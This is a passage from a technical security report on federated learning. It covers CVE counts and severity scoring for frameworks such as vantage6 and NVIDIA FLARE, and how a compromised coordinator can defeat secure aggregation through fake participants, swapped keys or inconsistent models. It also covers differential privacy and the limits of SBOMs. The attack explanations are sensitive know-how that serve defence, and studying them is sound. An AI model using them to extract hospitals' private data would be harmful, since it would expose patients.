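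In PySyft, a framework from the OpenMined community, researchers submit Python functions to a server, usually the data owner's, and someone there must approve each function before it runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31220 Detail* (2026), the software does not check the code for dangerous operations and runs approved code inside the server's own process. The human reviewer is therefore the only safeguard, and approving one malicious function can give an attacker control of the whole server. The entry lists no fixed version.

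PySyft had an earlier flaw of this kind. In May 2020, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU28154 Code Injection in PySyft* (2020) reported that the software passed unchecked input to "eval", a Python function that runs text as code. That flaw never received a CVE number.

### The 24 vantage6 flaws

The online list *vantage6* had 24 CVEs for the platform by October 2026. By component and by what went wrong, they divide roughly as follows:

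| Class | Server | Node | Web interface | Other or shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, sessions and tokens | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Permissions | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Insecure settings | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Code execution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Algorithm approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing encryption check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **3** | **2** | **3** | **24** |

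Two thirds of the flaws are in the server, and most of those are ordinary web-application mistakes that have little to do with machine learning. Several let an outsider find out which usernames exist, for instance by timing the server's replies. One is a predictable secret for signing login tokens, which belongs with the faults in keys and certificates.

The permission flaws are more specific to federations, where users from rival or unrelated organisations share one server. When an administrator moved a user to another organisation, the user kept the old permissions. If someone deleted a collaboration and a new one later received the same number, members of the new one might see the old one's results. Some settings accepted either a username or a user number, so a newcomer who registered the name "13" could receive rights meant for user number 13.

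Eighteen of the 24 have a conventional severity score. Four of these are 7.0 or higher, and none reaches the critical level of 9.0.

### Other frameworks

| Framework | Known CVEs in its own code | Published |
|---|---|---|
| vantage6 | 24 | 2023 to 2026 |
| NVIDIA FLARE | 7 | 2022 and 2026 |
| PySyft | 1 | 2026 |
| FATE | 1 | 2022 |
| Flower | None known | |
| OpenFL | None known | |

FATE is a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank. *CVE-2020-25459* (2022), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes the framework's only CVE, which has a score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.1 to 1.4.2. A function in FATE's decision-tree code let attackers read sensitive information during joint training. Because the flaw was in the training method itself, even a fully secure server would not have prevented the leak.

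These counts are best read as minimums, partly because unrelated projects share names. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flower package* describes a login bypass in a different Flower, a monitoring tool for the task-queue software Celery. Safety also has a changelog for a graphics library called OpenFL. A scanner that matches components by name alone could raise a false alarm about either federated learning framework, or attach a real warning to the wrong project.

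### Why a short list may mean little scrutiny

The CVE counts, highest for vantage6 and lowest for Flower and OpenFL, are probably a poor guide to which frameworks are most secure. A flaw gets a CVE only if someone looks for it, reports it and asks for a number, and the frameworks differ greatly in how often this happens.

FLARE's history shows how much finding flaws can depend on one person. Oliver Sellwood found three of its four CVEs from 2022, including the denial-of-service flaw listed in Safety's *PyPi* and a certificate-related pickle flaw listed in Ecosyste.ms. Sellwood and Elias Hohl shared credit for the fourth, the pickle flaw in FLARE's messages. No further CVE in FLARE's own code seems to have appeared until April 2026, though the FOBS flaw was there the whole time if the official version range is right.

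Some flaws are fixed without ever getting a CVE number. Safety lists 14 entries for FLARE up to version 2.5.2. Four are the CVEs from 2022, three concern dependencies, and the other seven have no CVE. One of those seven is a path traversal in the "ls" command, which NVIDIA fixed in version 2.1.1, about four years before it fixed the one in FileRetriever. The release notes for 2.7.2 also mention a "client-side vulnerability" in one training method, without giving a CVE number.

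Publication can also be slow. Two vantage6 flaws with CVE numbers from 2024 appeared on the list only in June 2026, and the FATE flaw has a CVE number from 2020 but was published in 2022.

The maintainers of vantage6, by contrast, have published CVEs even for trivial problems, such as a container image that revealed its web server's version. Many came out in batches, including five on 30 January 2024, which suggests that someone was reviewing the code systematically. The list's commentary treats the number of CVEs as a sign of "ongoing challenges in securing its complex distributed environment", but it could equally be a sign of openness. A hospital choosing a framework would learn more by asking who last reviewed the code and how quickly the maintainers fixed what the reviewers found.

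The CVEs counted here come from only four frameworks. By comparison, Saed and colleagues drew their GitHub data from 92 public projects related to federated learning, each with at least 300 stars, although some of those will be research code that nobody runs in production.

### Why scores for one flaw differ

The vantage6 pickle flaw has a score of 5.5 from GitHub, which published the CVE, and 7.2 from NVD. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score for a flaw that stays within one system is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

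$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four values describe how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person must take part.

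GitHub and NVD both scored exploitability at 1.23 but differed on impact. GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality as high, integrity as low and availability as none, for an impact score of 4.22. NVD rated all three as high, for 5.87. NVD's rating is more convincing, since an attacker who can run code through a pickle can usually change or delete data as well as read it.

Much of the remaining variation in scores comes from the privileges term. A flaw that is easy to exploit over the network and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 9.8 if the attacker needs no account, as with FLARE's pickle flaw; 8.8 if an ordinary account is enough, as with the FOBS flaw; and 7.2 if the attacker needs a highly privileged account, as with vantage6's pickle flaw in NVD's assessment.

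Severity scores are also sometimes wrong. OSV's *GHSA-cfpg-c974-jfhq* (2026) rates the PySyft flaw 9.8, which assumes that an attacker needs no account, but its own description refers to "low-privileged users". Requiring an ordinary account would lower the score to 8.8, and counting the approval step as another person's involvement would lower it to 8.0. A vantage6 flaw that allows unlimited password guesses (CVE-2025-43863) has an AI-generated score of 8.8 in the online list but 1.7 on CVELogic. The lower score is easier to defend because the attacker must already be inside the victim's logged-in session.

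The class assigned to a flaw can vary between databases. GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) classifies FLARE's pickle flaw as operating-system command injection, so a count of deserialization flaws in that database would miss it.

Some ratings include the likelihood of an attack, which the base score leaves out. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) rates the FOBS flaw only as medium, and its scoring takes into account that no exploit was public. EPSS, a separate system, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. The listed estimates are 24% for FLARE's 2022 pickle flaw (Fluid Attacks), 6.1% for vantage6's code injection flaw (CVELogic) and 0.7% for vantage6's pickle flaw (GCVE).

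None of these systems factors in who holds the accounts. In many companies an "ordinary account" belongs to an employee on the internal network, but in the hospital federation five outside organisations, each with its own security weaknesses, hold credentials that the server accepts. The coordinator should therefore treat the FOBS flaw almost as urgently as one that requires no login.

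## How faults in the coordinator's cryptographic software expose participants' updates

Secure aggregation is meant to keep each hospital's update private even from an attacker who has broken into the coordinator, because the coordinator holds only masked updates and their sum. This protection depends on software that correctly generates random numbers, exchanges keys and counts participants, and the coordinator runs or distributes most of that software.

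### Masks that cancel

Many current protocols build on one that Google researchers proposed in 2016. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, have each pair of participants agree on a secret random number, or mask. The participant who comes first in an agreed order adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it:

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} m_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} m_{v,u} \pmod R$$

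Here $x_u$ is the update of participant $u$, $m_{u,v}$ is the mask $u$ shares with participant $v$, and $y_u$ is what $u$ sends. "Modulo $R$" means numbers wrap around at $R$. With $R = 100$, for example, a positive total keeps only its last two digits, and −11 becomes 89.

Take three participants with updates 5, 7 and 9, and masks $m_{1,2}=30$, $m_{1,3}=45$ and $m_{2,3}=12$.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Total | Sent to the coordinator |
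|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +30 +45 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 7 | −30 +12 | −11 | 89 |
| 3 | 9 | −45 −12 | −48 | 52 |

The coordinator adds 80, 89 and 52 to get 221, which is 21 modulo 100, the same as 5 + 7 + 9. It can learn nothing about the 5 from the 80 alone, because a different pair of masks could have turned any other update into 80.

A real update contains millions of numbers, which the participant first scales and rounds to integers. Exchanging masks of that length would use a lot of bandwidth, so each pair of participants agrees on a short secret seed. Both machines then run the seed through a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same long series of random-looking numbers on each. For a weighted average, each participant multiplies its update by its number of records, and the coordinator divides the sum by the total number of records.

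### When a participant drops out

Suppose participant 3 loses its connection before sending the 52. The coordinator has 80 and 89, which add up to 69 modulo 100, but the correct sum of the two remaining updates is 12. The extra 57 is the sum of participant 3's two masks, 45 and 12, which the missing 52 would have cancelled.

The protocol prepares for this with secret sharing. Each participant splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other participant, encrypted so that the coordinator can deliver the shares but not read them. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the secret, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, for example, a participant can hide the number 34 as the starting height of a straight line and hand out the heights at the next three steps: 54, 74 and 94. Any two of these points fix the line and so reveal the 34.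 A single point fits a line from any starting height. (Real software does this arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

Rebuilding the masks can expose participant 3's update if participant 3 was merely slow. If its masked update, 52, arrives after the others have helped the coordinator recover the 57, the coordinator can add the two to get 109, which is 9 modulo 100, participant 3's update. Even an honest coordinator could learn the update this way by accident.

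Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give each participant a second, personal mask. If participant 3's personal mask is 34, it sends 86 instead of 52, and adding the 57 gives 43 rather than 9. The other participants help the coordinator recover the shared masks of a participant that dropped out, or the personal mask of one that stayed, but never both kinds for the same participant.

A compromised coordinator could try to get both by telling some participants that number 3 had dropped out and others that it had stayed. In the full version of the protocol, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, add a step to prevent this. The participants sign the list of survivors and reveal shares only after seeing at least $t$ signatures on the same list. Two conflicting lists would need $2t$ signatures. If $n_C$ of the $n$ participants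 collude with the server and sign both lists, the server can collect at most $n + n_C$ signatures. The protocol is therefore safe from this attack if

$$2t > n + n_C$$

Five hospitals that trust one another need a threshold of three. If one of them might collude with the server, they need a threshold of four, and the round then fails whenever two hospitals are offline.

The 2017 paper also describes a variant with less overhead, for a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn participants' updates. This variant omits the signatures and the consistency check, and the paper's published running times are for it. A framework's developers could truthfully advertise secure aggregation while offering only this variant, so a federation worried about break-ins should ask which version the framework implements.

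### Predictable randomness

Anyone who knows the masks 30 and 45 can subtract them from 80 to get participant 1's update, which is 5. Participants generate the secrets behind these masks on their own machines, but often with a library that the coordinator distributed.

Ordinary testing will not reveal a fault in that library. If a bad version made every mask zero, the participants would send 5, 7 and 9, the coordinator would still compute 21, and training would proceed normally. Reusing masks also leaks information. If participant 1's update in the next round is 8 and its masks are unchanged, it sends 83, and the coordinator learns that the update rose by 3. Some systems keep the same seeds for many rounds to save time, so their software has to derive new masks from those seeds each round.

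General cryptographic libraries have had faults of this kind. In 2006 a change to Debian Linux's version of OpenSSL, the library behind much of the internet's encryption, removed almost all the randomness from its key generator, leaving only about 32,768 possible keys for each key type and size on a given kind of machine. The keys worked normally, and the fault remained until 2008. Masks derived from such keys would still have cancelled correctly, but they would not have protected any participant's update. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that became public in 2014, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include private keys. A federated learning framework that uses such a library inherits its faults, however careful the framework's own developers are. Even research prototypes depend on outside code for the arithmetic that is easiest to get wrong.

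CVE-2025-43866 is a vulnerability in vantage6, a federated learning platform whose server could sign login tokens with a predictable secret. Users' software presents these tokens to prove who is logged in. According to CVELogic, before version 4.11.0 the server generated a version-1 UUID as the secret unless the operator supplied one.

A UUID is a 128-bit identifier meant to be unique. Version 1 combines the time, counted in steps of 100 nanoseconds, with a 14-bit sequence value and usually the machine's network address. None of this is meant to be secret. An attacker who knows the address and the hour in which the server created the secret has to consider

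$$\underbrace{3600 \times 10^7}_{\approx\, 2^{35}\ \text{clock ticks}} \times \underbrace{2^{14}}_{\text{sequence values}} \approx 2^{49} \approx 6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{possibilities}$$

A version-4 UUID has 122 random bits, or about $5 \times 10^{36}$ possibilities. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than $10^{20}$ years, while the first search would take at most about a week. If the attacker knew only the day of creation, that search would take up to about five and a half months, which is still feasible.

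An attacker who found the secret could forge a token and pose as another user, but CVELogic lists a score of only 1.7, perhaps because the attacker must know so much beforehand. An operator can avoid the problem by supplying a properly random secret, and should replace any secret that an older version generated.

### False public keys

Two participants without a private channel can agree on a seed through Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each creates a private key and a matching public key, then combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same seed, which an eavesdropper who sees only the public keys cannot work out.

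The coordinator relays these public keys, so a compromised coordinator can replace them. If it sends participant 1 two keys it generated itself instead of those from participants 2 and 3, it knows both of participant 1's masks and can remove them from the masked update of 80. It can also run the protocol separately with the other two participants and publish the correct total of 21, so that nobody notices anything unusual.

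Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2016 but considered it tolerable for phones, which had no independent way to recognise one another. They argued that the key exchange involves only a little code, which outsiders could audit, a trusted third party could run, or special hardware could attest to. An intruder who breaks in after an honest key exchange gains nothing from that exchange, even with a complete record of earlier messages.

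The 2017 version requires a registry that records each participant's public signing key and prevents anyone from registering a key in another's name. This only helps if the coordinator does not control the registry. If the coordinator runs FLARE's provisioning tool and the certificates it issues also authenticate the masking keys, an attacker who takes over that tool can defeat secure aggregation as well.

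FLARE's certificate software also had a serious flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) explains that versions before 2.1.2 used pickle to transport the certificate authority's credentials and unpacked them unsafely. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 because an attacker on the network might have been able to run code without an account. That code could probably have stolen the credentials or issued false certificates. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw, but a coordinator that upgraded promptly was still exposed to the pickle flaw in FLARE's ordinary messages.

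Key registration remains a weak point in recent work. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) requires the server to commit to a fixed list of public keys, and each participant checks that the keys it receives are on that list. This prevents the server from changing keys later, but the protocol assumes that the original registration was honest. Five hospitals can verify the registration more easily than a million phones can, because their administrators can compare key digests by telephone.

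### Fake participants and small groups

A coordinator with genuine keys for every participant can still learn an update if it controls the other participants. Suppose participants 2 and 3 in the example are fakes that contribute updates of zero. The masks cancel as usual, and the sum is 5, which is participant 1's update.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes an attack in which the server selects one real device and fills the rest of the round with devices it controls. Secure aggregation does not protect the real device's update, because it assumes that a certain fraction of the participants are honest.

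Hospitals know who their partners are, so they can spot invented partners more easily. But the software checks certificates rather than institutions, and an intruder could obtain valid certificates through a flaw like the one in FLARE's dashboard. Each hospital would do better to keep its own list of the other four hospitals' keys than to accept the list that arrives with a job.

A group of genuine participants can also be too small to hide individual updates. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three, a coordinator that colludes with one learns the sum of the other two. This matters most for federations of institutions, which can be very small.

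In the 2017 protocol, participants stop if the list of survivors is shorter than the threshold. The sites need to set this threshold themselves, because an intruder can lower it if it arrives in the coordinator's job settings.

A coordinator can expose a participant's update by repeating a round, even if every round meets the minimum group size. Suppose the minimum is two, and the coordinator computes a sum of 21 from all three participants' updates. It then falsely reports that the round failed and runs it again without participant 3. If the other two send the same updates, the new sum is 12, and the difference of 9 is participant 3's update. Participants can reduce this risk by refusing to contribute the same update to a second sum.

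### Different models for different participants

Secure aggregation assumes that an attacker cannot influence honest participants' inputs. In federated learning, however, the coordinator influences those inputs by sending the model from which each participant computes its update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how the coordinator can use this influence to isolate one participant's update, however many others take part and even if the secure aggregation protocol is perfect.

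The server sends the real model to its target and a crippled one to everyone else. The crippled model has parameters that make ordinary training produce no change. If participant 1 is the target, the updates become 5, 0 and 0:

| Participant | Update | Sent with the original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 |
| 3 | 0 | 43 |

The three messages add up to 205, or 5 modulo 100. With federated averaging, the server may receive whole models instead of changes, but it has the crippled model and can subtract the copies. The attack needs no fake participants or stolen keys. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that it requires only slight changes to the server, so a tampered library in the coordinator's image could plausibly make them.

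The participants with crippled models could notice that training had changed nothing, but the target would see nothing wrong. Pasquini and colleagues also developed a subtler version that suppresses the other participants' changes to only two parameters. The server prepares the target's model so that those two parameters change if a particular record is in the training batch. In tests on three image datasets, this method was about 99% accurate at detecting whether a chosen image was in a batch of up to 128 images, and more than 96% accurate in the worst setup. In a hospital federation, the equivalent would be finding out whether a particular patient's scan was in one hospital's training data.

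Pasquini and colleagues propose two main remedies:

- **Compare models.** Each participant signs a digest of the model it received and sends it to the others, who stop if any digest differs. This usually adds a round of messages.
- **Tie the masks to the model.** Each pair computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model. If two participants have different models, their masks do not cancel, and the coordinator gets a meaningless number. This needs no extra round.

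In the example, participants 2 and 3 might compute masks of 71 and 18 where participant 1 used 30 and 45. The coordinator's sum would then be 91 instead of 5. Both remedies require authentic public keys, and neither prevents the coordinator from sending the same harmful model to everyone.

*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack on classification models in which the server sends every participant a model with manipulated parameters. The server can then recover the participants' training inputs exactly, whatever the batch size. Under secure aggregation, it could still recover the data over enough rounds, but might not be able to tell whose data it was. The attack does not yet cover participants that take several training steps before replying, as is common in federated averaging.

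*Hear No Evil* (2025) investigates a defence in which participants try to recognise a harmful model and skip the round. Earlier researchers doubted that this would work because manipulated parameters can look like the result of normal training.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol in which the server learns an entry in the combined update only if at least a set number of honest participants contributed a non-zero value to it. With a minimum of two, the server would not learn the 5 in the example, because the other two contributions are zero. But the protocol reveals which entries each participant changed, which is sensitive for some models. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in a keyboard model, the non-zero entries can show which words someone has typed.

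### Newer protocols and the servers they assume

Much recent work aims to make secure aggregation faster or more resistant to bad participants. Secure aggregation can be slow when participants drop out. In Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 tests with 1,000 participants, the server's computing time rose from about 5 seconds with no dropouts to nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

One solution is for each participant to send a single message per round. *DisAgg* (2026) describes an earlier protocol of this type, OPA, in which a randomly chosen committee of participants holds shares of the keys and helps the server unmask the sum. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) and *NFSA* (2026) also aim for a single message, but both assume that the server follows the protocol.

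*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) focuses on participants that try to disrupt the sum. It needs three rounds of messages, while an earlier system with similar protection needs roughly 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants. *Armadillo* too assumes that the server follows the protocol. If committee members receive a faulty share, they file a complaint that reveals the key protecting it. A malicious server could provoke a false complaint about an honest participant and so obtain that key. Ma and colleagues also warn that two earlier systems, RoFL and ACORN-detect, claim privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof.

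| Protocol | Server covered by the privacy guarantee | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, full 2017 version | May break the rules | Trustworthy key registry |
| *Per-element Secure Aggregation* | May break the rules | Under a third of the committee colludes or drops out |
| *Secure Aggregation on Clinical EEG Data* | May break the rules after setup | Honest key registration |
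| *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* | Follows the protocol | Honest setup and at least two participants that do not collude |
| *Armadillo* | Follows the protocol | Limited collusion within the committee |
| *NFSA* | Follows the protocol | All other parties follow it too |

The older full protocol is a better starting point for defending against a compromised coordinator than several of its faster successors, if it also checks for inconsistent models.

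Committees add another risk because Armadillo's committee members keep their decryption keys for many rounds. An attacker who saved the encrypted messages passing through the server and later stole enough of those keys could read old updates. Ma and colleagues say that members must either stay uncompromised for as long as they use the keys, or replace the keys regularly and erase the old ones. The server must also give every round a new identifier, even after a crash or a retry. If it restored an old backup and reused an identifier, the security proof would no longer apply.

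Most of these protocols do not ensure that the coordinator reports the correct result. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which uses secure aggregation to compute private statistics, explains that a corrupted server can output any value because it is the only source of the final answer. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that plants backdoors in question-answering models, and finds that the server can extract useful signals about the training data even from combined updates. Some protocols verify the sum, but they still add heavy overhead for models with billions of parameters.

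### Encryption that the server did not require

Encryption does not protect data that the software accepts unencrypted. In vantage6, organisations can set up an encrypted collaboration, in which the server is not supposed to be able to read task inputs. Before version 4.2.0, the server did not check that these inputs were encrypted. According to CVELogic, a user could accidentally create a task with sensitive input, which the server would then store unencrypted in its database.

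This flaw, CVE-2024-22193, has a severity score of only 3.5 and depends on a user's mistake. Even if an honest coordinator never looked at the data, anyone who later broke into the database or obtained a backup could read inputs that the participants believed were encrypted. Upgrading the software would not by itself remove the copies already stored.

A server-side check for unencrypted input catches accidental mistakes, but an intruder who controls the server can turn it off. The user's software should therefore also refuse to send unencrypted input to an encrypted collaboration.

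### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the coordinator in the example would receive encrypted versions of 5, 7 and 9 and compute their encrypted sum, 21, which only the holder of the decryption key could read.

The protection that homomorphic encryption gives participants' updates depends on who holds the decryption key. If all participating hospitals share one key, an intruder who controls the server and steals the key from a single hospital can read everyone's updates. FLARE requires central provisioning for homomorphic encryption, so the system that prepares the keys needs as much protection as the root certificate.

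Encryption does not stop the coordinator from falsifying the total of the hospitals' updates. The coordinator could leave out one hospital, count another twice, or present a single hospital's encrypted update as the total. In the last case, the other hospitals would decrypt that hospital's private update without knowing it.

More complicated calculations on encrypted data create more room for error. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines a published scheme that tries to detect malicious updates without revealing them. The scheme's design leaks information about the updates even if the software implements it perfectly. It adds random noise to the updates before one server decrypts and compares them, but it uses the same noise each time. If the noise is 40, updates of 5 and 7 become 45 and 47, and the server can see they differ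 by 2. Using different noise for each update would stop the leak but make the comparison give wrong answers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result. A randomised method $M$ satisfies its basic form if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

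A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Federated learning systems usually limit the size of each update and add random noise. The unit of protection can be a whole participant instead of one person.

In central differential privacy, the coordinator adds noise after combining the updates. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a malicious server can skip this step. A bug or a tampered library could have the same effect. The hospitals could not easily tell, because they do not know what the sum was before the noise was added.

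The alternative is for the hospitals to add the noise themselves. In the local form, each adds enough to protect its own update. In the distributed form, each adds a smaller share, and the shares together protect the sum. Independent noise from $n$ hospitals adds up in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the choice has a large effect. If $\sigma$ is the amount of noise needed for protection, the figures for five hospitals are:

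| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum | Noise left if a compromised coordinator isolates one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator | $\sigma$ | None |
| Each hospital, a share | $\sigma$ | $0.45\sigma$ |
| Each hospital, the full amount | $2.24\sigma$ | $\sigma$ |

Fake participants or inconsistent models can isolate a hospital in this way. With 10,000 phones instead of five hospitals, distributed differential privacy would leave an isolated phone with only 1% of the intended noise, while local differential privacy would put 100 times as much noise into the sum. *Cutting Through Privacy* describes local differential privacy as the only robust defence against its attack that its authors know of, but acknowledges that it makes the model less useful.

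Even when hospitals add the noise themselves, the protection still depends on the code that generates it. If that code arrives with the coordinator's job, a compromised coordinator can send a version that adds too little noise. NVIDIA's FLARE documentation describes a safer arrangement in which a hospital's own administrator defines privacy filters that apply to every job and run before any filters in the job itself.

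## Software bills of materials: what they reveal and what they miss

When NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in FLARE on 28 April 2026, every federation using the framework needed to find out which version it was running, and where. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of software components with their versions and origins, can speed up this search. The coordinator can generate and keep one for each nightly image, then compare it with new advisories.

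### What an SBOM records

Most SBOMs use one of two formats: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Suppose the hospitals' coordinator has kept FLARE, whose package name is "nvflare", at version 2.7.1. A shortened CycloneDX file for its server image might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-04-28T11:05:00Z",
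    "component": { "type": "container", "name": "fl-server" }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "nvflare",
      "version": "2.7.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/nvflare@2.7.1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "purl", or package URL, gives the registry, name and version in one line, so other programs can easily look up the component. A full SBOM for the image would have hundreds of such entries. It would also record the dependencies between components and, ideally, a digest and a licence for each component.

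CycloneDX (since version 1.5) and SPDX (since version 3.0) can describe machine-learning models and datasets as well as code. A federation could use these entries to record who published its starting checkpoint and which data trained it. CycloneDX 1.6 added cryptographic assets, such as algorithms, certificates and keys, so a federation could also record when its root certificate expires. An entry for a key describes the key and need not contain it.

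### Source, build or finished image

A tool can generate an SBOM at several points in a program's life, and its contents depend on what exists at that point.

| Made from | What the tool reads | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Lists of required packages | Versions chosen later, and the operating system |
| Build | Packages the build downloads and compiles | Files that someone adds afterwards |
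| Finished image | Installed packages and files | Compiled or copied code without a package record |

Source code often contains only a project file, which states what the programmers asked for, such as "version 2.7 or later" of a library. A lock file records the exact version of every package that the installer chose, including the dependencies of dependencies. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, illustrate the difference with Gym, OpenAI's library for training AI systems by trial and error. Its project file names 15 packages. Syft and Trivy, two popular SBOM generators, reported only the five that had an exact version. After the researchers created a lock file, both tools reported 32.

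The best source for the coordinator's SBOM is the finished container image, because by then the installer has chosen every package version. But the image usually doesn't contain the tools that built it, so an SBOM of LiteLLM's image would not have listed the Trivy scanner through which attackers stole the project's publishing token. Zhou and colleagues note that some SBOM generators also read the folders that control a project's automated builds. Such a generator might have listed the scanner, but under a tag that by then pointed to different code.

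### Matching components to advisories

An SBOM contains no warnings. A vulnerability scanner has to compare it with a database of advisories, such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-100* (2026), the entry for the flaw in FLARE's dashboard (CVE-2026-24178). The comparison takes five steps:

1. The scanner reads the package URL and extracts the registry (PyPI), the name (nvflare) and the version (2.7.1).
2. It searches the database for advisories about a PyPI package of that name.
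3. It compares the version with the affected range, which here covers every version before 2.7.2. Since 2.7.1 comes before 2.7.2, the image matches.
4. It merges duplicates. The same flaw has a CVE number, a GitHub number and a Python database number, and should produce one alert.
5. It reports the flaw with its severity, 9.8, and the version that fixes it.

OSV published this entry at 19:36 UTC on 28 April, more than eight hours after the SBOM's timestamp. The coordinator could have found the match that evening from the stored list, without opening the image.

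The third step is harder than it looks, because a program that compared versions as plain text would put 2.3.10 before 2.3.9. The comparison must also place "2.7.2rc20", a release candidate, before the finished 2.7.2. The advisory lists all 20 release candidates of 2.7.2 as affected, so a coordinator testing one of them would still be vulnerable.

Inconsistent package names also cause problems. Zhou and colleagues found that Trivy changed "typing_extensions" to "typing-extensions", while Syft kept the original. Some databases use a different naming scheme. INCIBE's record for FLARE's serializer flaw lists the product as "cpe:2.3:a:nvidia:nvflare", which a scanner has to match to the PyPI name. The record also lists macOS and the Linux kernel, presumably because FLARE runs on them, so a crude matcher could flag every Linux machine.

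### VEX: saying that a flaw does not apply

The alert for nvflare 2.7.1 might still be a false alarm. The flaw is in the dashboard, which the coordinator may run from a separate image on another machine. A supplier can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which identifies a product, a flaw and a status: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. The coordinator, as the hospitals' supplier, could declare the server image "not affected" because that image never starts the dashboard. The hospitals' scanners could then hide the alert. The dashboard's own image would need a separate statement with the status "affected".

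VEX communicates a conclusion but does not test it. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone at the supplier still has to examine the code. In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) found that popular scanners also handled VEX statements inconsistently when they identified the same component differently.

A "not affected" statement can become false, for example if an administrator later starts the dashboard inside the server image. An intruder who controls the coordinator could also issue a false statement. For a critical flaw in the framework itself, a hospital should ask for the reason behind the statement rather than let its scanner hide the alert.

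### How accurate the lists are for Python

SBOM generators can produce very different results for the same project. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six of them on 3,287 GitHub repositories in C/C++, Java and Python. For Python, the average agreement between two tools' package lists was about 10%. When the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, each tool's output matched its earlier output on an average of only 47% of Python packages.

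They also compared the lists with a reference list for up to 100 Python projects:

| Generator | Projects | Listed packages that were correct | Reference packages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's tool | 36 | 73.8% | 58.5% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| Microsoft's sbom-tool | 100 | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.0% | 16.9% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.7% | 12.4% |

The sixth tool, ScanCode, found none of the packages. Some of the "incorrect" entries were probably real indirect dependencies that were not on the reference list. The missing packages are more clearly errors, because the dependencies on the reference list were fairly obvious.

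Zhou and colleagues got almost the opposite result. Given lock files, Syft and Trivy agreed perfectly and listed every package, in Python as well as Rust, Ruby and PHP. But the researchers checked the results against the same lock files the tools had read, so the test shows that the tools copy a lock file accurately, not that the lock file covers everything that runs. Many projects also lack a lock file. Of 220 such Python projects, the researchers could automatically create one for only 42.

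The two studies are compatible because much of the error comes from vague input. The coordinator's finished image contains exact versions and an installation record for most Python packages, so its SBOM should be much better than Wang and colleagues' figures suggest, at least for those packages.

In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested five SBOM generators on purpose-built projects in six languages, including Python. The tools were good at finding packages that a package manager had installed, but missed almost everything that entered during the build or while the program ran. The researchers conclude that none of the five can produce an SBOM reliable enough for security use. Part of the problem is that official bodies disagree about what counts as a component. For example, the US executive order on software security includes system libraries, but the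 definition from the US telecommunications agency NTIA does not.

### Compiled libraries inside Python packages

Many Python packages contain compiled libraries, written in languages such as C, that the maintainers copied in when they built the package. Pillow, a popular image-handling package, contains 16. According to Seth Larson, a developer in the Python community quoted by Socket, common tools such as Syft and the scanner Grype detected none of them.

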